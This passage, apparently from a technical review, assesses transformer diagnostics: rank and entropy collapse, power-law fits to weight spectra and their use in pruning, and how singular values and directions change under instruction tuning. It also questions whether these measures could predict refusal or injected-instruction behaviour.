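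Residual connections help by turning the output into a sum over paths, some passing through every layer and others through one or none. To see which paths matter, Dong and colleagues trained small transformers to memorise random labels, sort letters and pick out the outer points of a set, then made predictions using only paths of one length. Paths through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorising, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on finding outer points, while long paths did little better than guessing.

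The theorem's main practical lesson is that a working transformer avoids collapse through parts the theorem leaves out. We can't use the theorem to determine how close a particular trained model is to collapsing.

### What residual connections, masks and normalisation change

Dong and colleagues proved that some weight settings avoid collapse when residual connections are present, but their proof doesn't show what happens with typical weights. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) studied random initial weights and found that tokens still align as depth grows, but more slowly than without residual connections. Its formulas assume that every token attends equally to all others and that the feed-forward networks are linear. For 100 tokens that start at right angles to one another, the formulas give an average correlation between tokens of 0.01 after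 one layer, 0.39 after six and 0.98 after twelve. Shrinking each layer's contribution in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, keeps the predicted correlation below 0.02 at any depth.

Noci and colleagues also explain why the alignment matters. When all tokens have the same vector, a head produces the same output whichever tokens it attends to. Changing its query or key weights then has no effect, so the gradients for those weights are zero and the head cannot learn which tokens to attend to. In their German-to-English translation experiments, deeper models began training with more closely aligned tokens and had more difficulty escaping that alignment. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that another remedy, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, also keeps the correlation below 1 at initialisation.

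Language models with a causal mask need a separate analysis. The cubic rate depends on all tokens being able to share one attention pattern, which the mask prevents because the first token can attend only to itself. For example, applying the two-token head with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) repeatedly to the values 4 and 2 gives (4, 3), then (4, 3.5), then (4, 3.75). The difference halves in each layer because the head's second eigenvalue is 0.5. If a residual connection adds the old values back each time, the difference relative to the size of the values is multiplied by 0.75 in each layer. An attention sink with a short value vector can slow the mixing further.

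In both versions of the example, the second token drifts towards the first. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove a general form of this limit. If every layer has the same attention matrix and each token after the first reads at least two tokens, only the first token's influence on the output does not shrink to zero as the number of layers grows. They call this a degenerate case that many mechanisms prevent in practice. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, likewise find that masked attention on its own leads to exponential rank collapse, and that the collapse is slower when masks let each token read only a few others or only its neighbours.

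Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, plays no role in rank collapse. But their derivation rescales the columns of X, whereas layer normalisation rescales each token's row. Wu and colleagues refute the conclusion, showing that collapse still happens for certain classes of value weights, but that attention with normalisation is generally much more expressive than researchers had assumed.

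Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, reaches a different result by measuring exact rank, the number of independent directions among the tokens. He proves that, under mild conditions, layer normalisation leaves this rank unchanged and adding a residual connection raises it for almost any rank-deficient input. He concludes that residual connections obstruct collapse even without feed-forward networks, which are needed instead to create features that attention cannot.

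Exact rank can miss rank collapse because tiny differences between token vectors count as much as large ones. A hundred vectors can point in almost the same direction and still have rank 100. Cirrincione's theorem is therefore compatible with the near-perfect alignment that Noci and colleagues calculate.

### Collapse as the context grows

Long texts can cause collapse within a single layer. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this rank collapse in width, to distinguish it from collapse in depth. In their analysis of attention with random weights and orthogonal tokens, the largest singular value of the attention matrix tends to 1 as the number of tokens T grows, while the second-largest shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The matrix approaches rank one, so all tokens receive nearly the same average.

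In untrained models of the BERT family, stable rank fell quickly towards 1 as the number of tokens, T, grew. Subtracting 1/T from every entry of the attention matrix removes the dominant direction, and stable rank then grows in proportion to T.

The result does not carry over directly to models with a causal mask. If each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the second eigenvalue is 0.5 for a text of any length. The second singular value never falls below 0.437, its value for two tokens, so the gap that drives the collapse cannot form in the same way. The theorem and experiments also concern untrained models, and training can change attention completely.

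### Entropy collapse and the query-key spectrum

The entropy of an attention row is high when a token spreads its attention across many tokens and zero when it attends to only one. Entropy collapse means the average entropy becomes very low. Zhai and colleagues found that training tends to stall when this happens (cited in Bao, Hataya and Karakida, 2024, *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*).

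Because rank collapse is often associated with uniform attention, the two failures can look like opposites. In fact entropy and rank vary independently, as four patterns over 100 tokens show:

| Attention pattern | Average entropy | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Every token reads only the first | 0 | 1 |
| Every token reads only itself | 0 | 100 |
| Every token reads all tokens equally (no mask) | 4.61 | 1 |
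| Every token reads itself and all earlier tokens equally | 3.64 | 100 |

Bao, Hataya and Karakida try to explain both failures through the eigenvalues of W_QK, which can be computed from the weights without any input text. They model the tokens as a random walk and replace softmax with a piecewise linear function. In this model, attention concentrates on a few positions when the eigenvalues cluster around a nonzero value, and is nearly uniform when they average zero. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace of W_QK, and the sum of their squares is the trace of W_QK squared, so anyone can check the condition without computing the eigenvalues themselves.

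They argue that a tight cluster prevents both failures. A large eigenvalue sum forces W_QK to be large, which loosens the bound of Dong and colleagues, and a small spread keeps entropy high. Their argument about rank is weak, because a looser upper bound allows slower collapse but doesn't prove it. Their "localisation" measures which tokens contribute to the gradient, not how low the entropy is, and in their simulations it rose together with entropy. A clustered spectrum therefore doesn't indicate sharply peaked attention rows.

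To test the idea, Bao, Hataya and Karakida trained a language model on Wikipedia text with a penalty that pushes the eigenvalues towards such a cluster. Stronger penalties gave a smaller eigenvalue scale, higher entropy and better next-token predictions. The model had only one layer and one head, so it could not show collapse with depth. Its W_QK could also have full rank, whereas in each head of the original transformer W_QK is a 512 × 512 matrix with rank at most 64. At least 448 of that matrix's eigenvalues are therefore zero, so they cannot all cluster around a nonzero value.

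### Measuring collapse in a trained model

Published studies measure rank collapse in several ways, including the relative residual, the average cosine between pairs of token vectors, effective rank and stable rank. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. These measures can give opposite results, as two artificial sets of 100 token vectors show. In the set with one long vector, all the token vectors are at right angles to each other, and 99 have length 1 while one has length 100. In the set with a shared component, each token vector is the sum of the same vector of length 10 and its own vector of length 1. The shared vector and the 100 individual vectors are all at right angles to each other.

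| | One long vector | Shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Effective rank | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Average cosine | 0 | 0.99 |
| Relative residual | 0.995 | 0.099 |

The relative residual here measures a matrix's size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the nearest x is the average row. The two sets have practically the same singular values, so neither rank measure can separate them. Stable rank suggests total collapse in both, but no two tokens are alike in the set with one long vector. In the set with a shared component, subtracting the average vector leaves 100 clearly different tokens, so even the high cosine exaggerates the loss of information.

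Long first-token vectors like the one in Qwen3-4B make this a practical problem. A careful measurement takes four steps:

1. Save the hidden states of each layer for a set of texts of equal length, and note whether they come from before or after normalisation.
2. Leave out the opening token and rescale every remaining row to length 1.
3. Compute the average cosine. With rows of equal length, the relative residual adds nothing, since its square is (1 − 1/N)(1 − average cosine) for N tokens.
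4. Subtract the average row and compute the effective rank of what remains, to see whether the tokens still differ in many directions.

Reports of rank also need to specify the matrix. Nait Saada and colleagues report the stable rank of XXᵀ, whose singular values are the squares of those of X. For the same tokens, the stable rank of XXᵀ is therefore always at least as close to 1 as that of X.

Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, applied four measures to GPT-2 and two other small trained models before and after compressing their attention weights by keeping only the largest singular values. After compression, all four measures moved towards collapse at nearly every layer. At layer 8 of GPT-2, effective rank fell from 4.21 to 3.55 and the average cosine rose from 0.61 to 0.69. Compression had the opposite effect in untrained networks. In a synthetic eight-layer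 model, it raised the final layer's effective rank from 17.5 to 39.9. Effects found in networks at initialisation may therefore go in the opposite direction in trained ones.

The absolute values are less reliable. In another of Kalvakolanu's experiments, uncompressed GPT-2 has an effective rank of 3.16 at the same layer, and compression lowers it to 2.93. The two baselines differ by 1.05, which is more than the effect of compression in either experiment. The tests also used only a small set of sentences, and the rank of a hidden-state matrix cannot exceed the number of tokens in the text. An effective rank of 3 or 4 therefore does not prove that GPT-2 has undergone rank collapse.

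### Copying and counting

Most of this work predicts whether a network can train and what functions it can express. Barbero and colleagues come closest to predicting behavior, but they study a different kind of collapse. Rank collapse makes the vectors for the tokens within one text alike, whereas their "representational collapse" brings together the last-token vectors of two different texts. If those two vectors are identical, the model makes the same next-token predictions for both texts.

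Their theorem compares a text with the same text with its last token repeated once. It assumes that information about position fades with distance and that token vectors and attention scores stay within fixed limits. Each token's share of attention then becomes very small in a long text, so one extra copy barely changes the average. The residual connection adds no difference, because both texts end in the same token. The two final vectors therefore become arbitrarily close as the text grows.

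Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two values that are very close can be stored as the same number. Suppose a head averages evenly over a 0 followed by 49 ones, which gives 0.98. Adding another 1 raises the average to 0.9804. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values in this range are 0.0039 apart, so both averages round to 0.9805, and a model with only this number could not tell 49 ones from 50.

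Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Google's open model Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the ones in two sequences that differed by a single extra 1, then compared its last-layer representations of the two. The difference approached the limit of machine precision at a sequence length of about 50. It shrank more slowly when the sequences contained random digits instead of repeated ones. When the model had to copy a long string of ones, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the representations distinct.

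The behavioral tests used Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model from 2024. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in 0, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did much better when asked for the first digit of a row of ones beginning with 0. A hint that the answer was not necessarily 1 helped considerably, as did replacing the row of ones with alternating ones and zeros. In the counting tasks, which included sums of ones and repeated words in a sentence, errors rose quickly with length. The most common answer by far was 100, which suggests that the model was defaulting to a common number instead of counting.

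The theorem explains only part of this. It applies to counting, where one text is the other with its last token repeated, but not to a row of ones that ends in 0 instead of 1. Barbero and colleagues explain the copying failures with a separate bound on how much an input token can affect the output. Information from an early token can reach the end by many routes through intermediate tokens, while information from the last token has only one. This fits the better results for the first digit, but the bound is an upper limit, so a token with many routes may still have little influence.

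Barbero and colleagues also measured representations in Gemma but errors in Gemini, so they do not show that prompts with closer representations are the ones a given model gets wrong. That would require both measurements in one model on the same prompts. Because the collapse occurs between texts, no spectrum computed from a single text can reveal it.

### Refusal, instruction following and manipulation

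None of these studies tests whether rank collapse predicts refusal, instruction following, prompt injection or jailbreaks. The closest claims concern models with altered attention. Nait Saada and colleagues note that the Differential Transformer, which subtracts one attention matrix from another, showed better retrieval of key information and fewer hallucinations. They interpret the subtraction as removing the dominant direction that causes collapse, but they did not themselves measure hallucinations.

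Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, trained models that average several sets of attention scores before applying softmax. They report less rank collapse in the upper layers. They also report that, at 1.2 billion parameters, their model averaged 48.9% on eight knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for ordinary attention. The design also changes how much attention goes to punctuation and special tokens, so we cannot attribute the gain to rank alone.

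Rank collapse may also be a poor predictor of safety-relevant behavior in particular, because a model needs distinct token representations both to refuse a harmful request and to comply with it. Severe collapse should damage nearly everything the model does, and its absence doesn't indicate whether the model will refuse or comply. The results of Barbero and colleagues suggest a narrower risk, that a model could lose track of a short instruction in a long, repetitive prompt, although they tested digits and words rather than instructions.

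## Fitting power laws to weight matrices

According to the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, the large eigenvalues computed from a well-trained weight matrix follow a power law, and its exponent, alpha, tracks the quality of the model. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney set out the theory in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

### Comparing a weight matrix with random numbers

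The first step is to compute the correlation matrix X = WᵀW/N, where W is a weight matrix with N rows and M columns, transposed if necessary so that N is at least M. The M eigenvalues of X are the squared singular values of W divided by N. Some software omits this division, which rescales the eigenvalues but doesn't change the power-law exponent alpha.

The second step is to plot a histogram of the eigenvalues and compare it with what random numbers would produce. If the entries of W are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance σ², the histogram of a large matrix approaches the Marchenko-Pastur curve:

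ρ(λ) = (Q / 2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

Here Q = N/M, and the curve is zero outside the edges λ₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)². A square random matrix has eigenvalues between 0 and 4σ², and one with four times as many rows as columns has eigenvalues between 0.25σ² and 2.25σ². An eigenvalue of 3σ² is a sign of structure in the taller matrix but is within the random range for the square one.

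Networks usually start training from random weights, so eigenvalues far above the upper edge of the Marchenko-Pastur curve suggest that training has added structure to the matrix. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, contrast two image classifiers. In LeNet5, a 1998 design that they retrained on handwritten digits, the curve fits most eigenvalues of a 2,450 by 500 layer. The curve's upper edge is at about 3.5, and a few separate eigenvalues reach about 25. In a 4,096 by 1,000 layer of AlexNet, from 2012, no Marchenko-Pastur curve fits well. The histogram falls off gradually, and a power law with an alpha of about 2.25 describes it better.

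They arrange such histograms into "5+1" phases: random-like, bleeding-out (some eigenvalues just past the edge), bulk+spikes (a few far past it, as in LeNet5), bulk-decay, heavy-tailed (as in AlexNet) and rank-collapse. Rank-collapse here means that a weight matrix has many eigenvalues at zero, and is unrelated to the collapse of token representations. LeNet5 reached 99.25% test accuracy without a heavy tail, so a small network on an easy task can be very accurate in an early phase.

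### Fitting alpha

A power law has the form ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α) between a threshold λ_min and the largest eigenvalue λ_max. Doubling λ cuts the number of eigenvalues above it to a half if α is 2 and to a quarter if α is 3, so a lower α means a heavier tail.

The person fitting the curve must decide where the tail begins. WeightWatcher, the open-source program that Martin maintains, tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. A quicker rule places the threshold at the peak of the histogram. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaPruning*, use that rule and then apply the Hill estimator:

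α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

The sum runs over the k eigenvalues above the threshold. With a threshold of 1 and tail eigenvalues of 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4, the logarithms add up to 2.67 and alpha is 2.50. If the largest eigenvalue is 8 instead of 4, alpha falls to 2.19.

The formula returns a number whether or not the data follow a power law. Applying it to the Marchenko-Pastur curve of a large square matrix, which contains only noise and has no power-law tail, gives these results:

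| Threshold | σ² | 2σ² | 3σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eigenvalues above it | 39% | 18% | 6% |
| Fitted alpha | 2.5 | 4.3 | 9.4 |

A true power law would give the same alpha at every threshold. At the lowest threshold, pure noise has an alpha that the theory associates with good training. Anyone reporting alpha should therefore also report the threshold, the fit distance and the comparison with the random curve. Weight updates need a separate noise baseline.

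Even good fits usually cover a short range of eigenvalues. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) quotes a rule of thumb in its appendix that a power law is meaningful if it holds over at least two to three powers of ten. Most layers are too small to meet this rule. A tail of 1,000 eigenvalues typically spans a factor of about 32 from the threshold to the largest eigenvalue when alpha is 3, and a factor of about 10 when alpha is 4. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) advises against using a power-law fit when the histogram has no straight section on logarithmic axes, which usually happens when alpha exceeds 4.

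### Averaging over layers

A network has many weight matrices, so researchers reduce their alphas to one number in one of two ways:

- Average alpha is the plain mean, (1/L) Σ αₗ, over L matrices.
- Weighted alpha, written α̂, is (1/L) Σ αₗ log₁₀ λ_max,ₗ. It gives more weight to matrices with a large top eigenvalue.

Some papers print the second formula without the factor 1/L. A sum grows with the number of layers, so it would partly measure depth.

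Multiplying a weight matrix by a constant doesn't change average alpha, but it does change weighted alpha and can reverse a comparison. A layer with an alpha of 2 and a top eigenvalue of 10 scores 2.00, while one with an alpha of 4 and a top eigenvalue of 3 scores 1.91, which is slightly better. If all the eigenvalues are ten times larger, the scores become 4.00 and 5.91, and the first layer is clearly better. When the top eigenvalue is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so a higher alpha improves the score, contrary to the theory. Several of the ResNet image classifiers in Martin and Mahoney's early tests have negative weighted alphas for this reason.

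Leaving out extreme layers can also make the average alpha improve when one layer gets worse. In the contest study, Martin and Mahoney exclude layers with an alpha of 8 or more, on the grounds that the fit is poor or the matrix nearly random. If nine layers have an alpha of 3 and a tenth has 7.9, the average is 3.49. If the tenth layer's alpha rises to 8.1, that layer is excluded and the average improves to 3.00.

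### What low and high values are supposed to mean

Martin and Mahoney interpret a low alpha as a sign that the matrix has captured correlations in the training data at many scales. Martin and colleagues expect well-trained networks to have alphas between 2 and 4 and associate values near 2 with the best test performance. They take values far above 6 to mean that the power law fits poorly, and that the layer may be undertrained or too large for its data. They acknowledge that the meaning of "size scale" is less clear for images and text than it is in physics.

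Alpha values in the favourable range are common. In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) found an alpha between 2 and 4 in 70 to 80% of nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 network designs. An alpha of 3 therefore does little to distinguish one published model from another.

An experiment on batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each weight change, gives the most direct evidence that training affects the tail. Martin and Mahoney trained a small version of AlexNet with batch sizes from 500 down to 2. At 250 and above, the first fully connected layer looked random. At 32, separate eigenvalues were clearly visible, and at 2 the histogram looked heavy-tailed. Test accuracy rose as the batches shrank. Batch size therefore affected both the spectrum and accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that the heavy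 tail caused the better accuracy.

### Ranking published vision models

The first large test used more than 50 image classifiers whose developers had published their test accuracy. In the VGG family, weighted alpha fell from 1.84 for the least accurate model (69.0%) to 0.81 for the most accurate (74.3%). Among 15 ResNets, it fell from 1.94 for a model with 62.5% accuracy to −1.74 for the most accurate (79.3%), although some smaller models were far from the trend.

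Martin and Mahoney counted eight of eleven further families as successes and three as counterexamples. In one counterexample, FDMobileNet, weighted alpha rose from 6.4 to 7.1 as accuracy rose from 44% to 65%, when it should have fallen. The count of successes is generous, since it includes SqueezeNet, a family of two models in which the slightly more accurate one has the higher weighted alpha.

The later study by Martin and colleagues compared weighted alpha with simpler measures. The figures below are R², the share of the variation in test error that a straight-line fit accounts for:

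| Model family | Number of models | Weighted alpha | Log of the largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Weighted alpha did better on the ResNets, but the largest eigenvalue, which doesn't require fitting a power law, did slightly better on the other two families. Three of the families have six models or fewer, and the models within each family differ mainly in depth, so almost any quantity that changes steadily with depth would correlate well.

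Martin and colleagues also ran the comparison on a wider collection of more than 400 models, but their summary covers only 108 of them. It includes only architectures with at least five data points and a positive correlation between the metric and test error. The summary can't be used to estimate how often the method fails, because it leaves out the architectures where the correlation had the wrong sign. They also advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

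Other statistics of the weights also predict accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) describes predictors trained on 120,000 small image classifiers. Using only simple weight statistics, they ranked networks by accuracy with an R² above 0.98. Unlike alpha, these predictors must be trained on many networks of known accuracy. Their success still weakens the argument that alpha's correlation with accuracy confirms the theory behind it.

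### The generalization contest

Entrants in a contest at the 2020 NeurIPS conference had to predict how well networks would perform on new data. The organizers supplied about 150 image classifiers, grouped by depth, with training settings such as batch size varied within each group. Martin and Mahoney tested average alpha and the largest eigenvalue separately on these classifiers and found a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined.

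Four invented models show how this can happen:

| Model | Layers | Average alpha | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3.0 | 80% |
| B | 6 | 2.5 | 82% |
| C | 12 | 4.0 | 90% |
| D | 12 | 3.5 | 92% |

Between models of the same depth, the one with the lower alpha is more accurate. Across all four models, however, higher alphas go with higher accuracy, and choosing the model with the lowest alpha selects B instead of D.

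In the real data, the reversal occurred among 54 networks trained to read house numbers. The other 96 networks classified small photographs. The table gives each metric's average rank correlation with test accuracy within groups of networks of equal depth. The theories behind these metrics predict negative correlations for all three.

| Metric | Photographs | House numbers | House numbers, all depths combined |
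|---|---|---|---|
| Average alpha | −0.41 | −0.63 | Rises with accuracy |
| Log of the largest eigenvalue | +0.61 | +0.36 | Falls with accuracy |
| Weighted alpha | +0.11 | −0.53 | Falls with accuracy |

Martin and Mahoney conclude that alpha describes the shape of the spectrum and responds to training settings, while the largest eigenvalue describes its scale and responds to large changes such as depth. Weighted alpha multiplies the two, and they argue that this corrects the paradox and explains the metric's earlier success.

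That explanation fits the house-number networks but not the photograph networks, where weighted alpha had almost no relation to accuracy within groups (average R² of 0.09). In one group, the rank correlation was +0.70, which is the wrong sign. Martin and Mahoney suggest that many of these networks were overtrained, since test accuracy often fell as training accuracy rose. They may be right, but overtraining is one of the faults a user without test data would most want the metric to detect.

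### Language models

The evidence for language models is weaker. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT2-small have the same architecture, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better text. Weighted alpha is 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small, so it incorrectly ranks GPT as the better model. Martin and colleagues attribute this to "scale collapse", in which some layers of a poorly trained model have abnormally small top eigenvalues. They recommend examining alpha separately in such cases. Here alpha ranks the models correctly, since some GPT layers have alphas as high as 12, while none in GPT2-small exceeds 6.

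Average alpha is less useful for comparing the larger GPT2 models. It is 3.82 for the medium model, 3.97 for the large one and 3.81 for the largest, while weighted alpha falls steadily across the three. So weighted alpha works for comparing well-trained models and average alpha for finding poorly trained ones. A user who doesn't know which kind of model they have may get different answers from the two metrics.

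In a more controlled study, Yang and colleagues trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, learning rate, width and depth. They compared 28 metrics with each model's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. Measures of spectral shape, including alpha and related fits, tracked BLEU better than measures of matrix size did. The size measures instead tracked the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on test data. A model with a small gap can still perform poorly. For example, a model that scores 60% in training and 58% in testing has a smaller gap than one that scores 90% and 80%, but does much worse on the test data.

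Unusually high learning rates made Simpson's paradox reappear, so the trend across all models was opposite to the trend within groups. Yang and colleagues reply that the theory applies to well-trained models and that poorly trained ones distort the overall trend. For models with the best training settings, the shape measures predicted the order correctly.

They also tested 51 published language models from families such as BERT and GPT2. They expected larger and deeper models to have lower values, so they tested whether the metrics could rank models by size rather than by measured accuracy. Shape measures again did better than size measures, but no metric had a particularly strong rank correlation. On 24 small BERT models, a measure from a modified power-law fit correctly favoured wider models but wrongly favoured shallower ones. Stable rank did poorly because it rises with the width of a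 matrix regardless of the model's quality.

### Heavy tails without learned correlations

A power-law spectrum does not prove that a matrix has captured correlations in data. The random matrix theory that Martin and Mahoney use includes matrices whose entries are independent but follow a power law. If the probability of an entry of size x falls as x^(−3.5), the eigenvalues of a very large matrix have an alpha of 2.25, the value fitted to AlexNet, even though the matrix has no correlations. Martin and Mahoney say that they use such matrices only as a model of strongly correlated weights, and that a heavy-tailed spectrum need not mean heavy-tailed entries. Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix and fitting it again would help to show whether the power law comes from correlations or from the entries themselves, since shuffling destroys correlations but keeps the entries.

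Researchers also disagree about why training produces heavy tails. Martin and colleagues list several possibilities, including random noise that training multiplies into the weights at each step, and doubt that one mechanism explains every case. Newer theory gives more support to learning as a cause. Lu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which the eigenvalues outside the random bulk correspond to the features a simplified network was meant to learn, and other work from that year that derives heavy tails from the interaction between those eigenvalues and the bulk. These results show how learning can produce a heavy tail in simplified networks, but not that a heavy tail in a published model must come from learning.

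Developers can also produce a heavy tail deliberately. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes adding weighted alpha to the training loss, after experiments in which lower values went with higher test accuracy. A model trained this way has a low weighted alpha partly because training minimised it directly, so the value is no longer independent evidence of quality.

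### Setting pruning rates

The clearest practical use of alpha in language models is pruning, which makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. Most methods remove the same share of weights from every layer. Lu and colleagues instead remove fewer from layers with a low alpha, on the theory that those layers have learned more. They average alpha within each transformer layer and convert it into a pruning rate:

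rateᵢ = η [ (αᵢ − α_min)/(α_max − α_min) · (s₂ − s₁) + s₁ ]

The settings s₁ and s₂ control how much the rates can differ, and η scales the rates to reach the overall target. Suppose three layers of equal size have alphas of 2, 3 and 4, s₁ is 0.8, s₂ is 1.2 and the target is 70%. The rates are then 56%, 70% and 84%.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, with 70% of its weights removed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model starts at 5.68. With Wanda, a method for choosing which weights to remove within a layer, the results were:

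| Basis for the pruning rates | Perplexity | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every layer | 85.77 | 36.7% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 246.84 | 33.2% |
| Stable rank | 41.24 | 39.7% |
| OWL, an earlier method based on outlying activations | 24.57 | 43.4% |
| Alpha | 23.86 | 44.4% |

This is better evidence than a correlation across published models, because Lu and colleagues changed the pruning rates and measured the effect on the same model. Alpha carries useful information about layers, although its advantage over OWL is small at this level.

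Light fine-tuning after pruning removed much of the benefit of alpha-based rates. With SparseGPT, another pruning method, average accuracy at 70% pruning was 41.5% with uniform rates and 45.5% with alpha-based rates. After fine-tuning, uniform rates gave 49.0% and alpha-based rates 49.5%.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B with a low-rank method, which discards each matrix's smallest singular values. The model did better when they compressed the low-alpha layers more than the others. A heavy-tailed matrix has much of its strength in a few directions, so it loses little when the weak directions are removed. A low alpha therefore doesn't simply mean that a layer matters more, and whether the layer can tolerate compression depends on the method.

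### From average accuracy to a particular behavior

All of these studies relate alpha to overall performance: test accuracy, translation quality, perplexity or average benchmark scores. We can't tell from any of those outcomes whether a model refuses a harmful request, follows an injected instruction or contains a backdoor.

There are also mathematical reasons to doubt that alpha could detect such differences. Like any measure built on singular values alone, it ignores the directions of the singular vectors, and small updates barely change it. Suppose a tail has an alpha of 3, and fine-tuning adds an update whose largest singular value is 1% of the smallest singular value in the tail, including the one at the threshold. Each singular value in the tail can then change by at most 1%. If the tail keeps the same number of eigenvalues, the Hill estimate must stay between 2.85 and 3.17, however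 much the model's behavior changes. Averaging alpha over hundreds of matrices further shrinks the effect of a change confined to one of them.

Martin and colleagues say their methods can find problems that training and test accuracy miss. In one example, they compare a small ResNet before and after compression. Two layers of the original had alphas far above 6, which they interpret as undertraining. Compression removed this anomaly, yet accuracy fell slightly, from 91.45% to 91.02%. The example shows that alpha can reveal unusual layers, but they did not link those layers to a specific fault in the network's behavior.

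Heavy-tailed self-regularization has occasionally appeared in work on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) built DETONATE, a benchmark of about 100,000 image pairs for testing whether image generators produce hateful pictures about race, gender or disability. Each pair contains an acceptable and a hateful image made from the same prompt. They also propose a way of training generators to prefer the acceptable images, and use the theory to argue that this training does not overfit.

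A generator that doesn't overfit could still produce hateful images, because it could generalise very well from training data that taught it the wrong preference. Prasad and colleagues measure safety in other ways, including a score for how distinctly a model represents safe and unsafe images internally. To use weighted alpha as a safety measure, someone would have to compute it for many generators, measure how often each produces hateful images, and check whether alpha predicts that rate better than general image quality does.

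## Comparing spectra before and after instruction tuning

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out requests. They publish many models in both versions, which lets researchers compare spectra across a large and undisputed change in behavior. A spectral measure that barely differs between the two versions is a poor candidate for detecting subtler changes in behavior.

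This further training, called post-training, usually combines several methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference training takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, most often through direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the research on reinforcement learning uses mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer.

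### Singular values stay and directions turn

Any weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the output and input directions. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, used this decomposition to study which part is responsible for a change in behavior. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on a card game where the player combines four numbers into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test, which checked whether the skill carried over to a new rule.

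Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in supervised training and then declined, and reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, models and game, reports that Llama's accuracy peaked at 17.5%, fell to 9.0% after full supervised training and rose to 15.4% after reinforcement learning. Singular values changed by no more than about 0.005.

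Jin and colleagues then built hybrid models by restoring parts of the late supervised model to what they were at its peak. Restoring only the singular values hardly changed accuracy under either rule, while restoring only the directions changed it much more. They found the same pattern when they undid the reinforcement learning stage.

The two sets of singular values were almost identical, so exchanging them to make the hybrids barely changed the matrix, and restoring all the directions nearly recreated the earlier model. The hybrids therefore confirm only that this training worked through directions, and they don't show what a large change in singular values would do.

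The amount of rotation is also unsettled. The earlier paper reports angles of 25 to 30 degrees for the leading directions of one first-layer matrix, rising towards 90 degrees for the weakest. The later paper reports less than 1 degree for groups of up to 384 leading input directions. These angles depend on the matrix and on how many directions the calculation includes.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, tested a wider range of models. They express each weight update in the base model's own directions:

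P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀

The diagonal entries of P strengthen or weaken existing connections between input and output directions, and for small updates they approximate the changes in the singular values. The off-diagonal entries connect input directions to output directions they were not originally paired with. If the matrix is not square, part of the update may fall outside these directions.

An update can change a matrix without changing its spectrum. For example, suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), so its singular values are 2 and 1. Rotating its output by 10 degrees gives the rows (1.97, −0.17) and (0.35, 0.98). The singular values are still exactly 2 and 1, but every output points in a different direction. Off-diagonal entries account for 99% of the sum of the update's squared entries.

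Qi and colleagues examined 29 training steps in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the vectors of singular values before and after each step was always above 0.9999. This is a lenient test, because cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling and even a value of 0.9999 allows the vectors to differ by 1.4% of their length. In a more informative test, they removed the diagonal part of each update and measured the effect on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved the average score by at least one point, the model without the diagonal part scored within 4.3 points of the full model.

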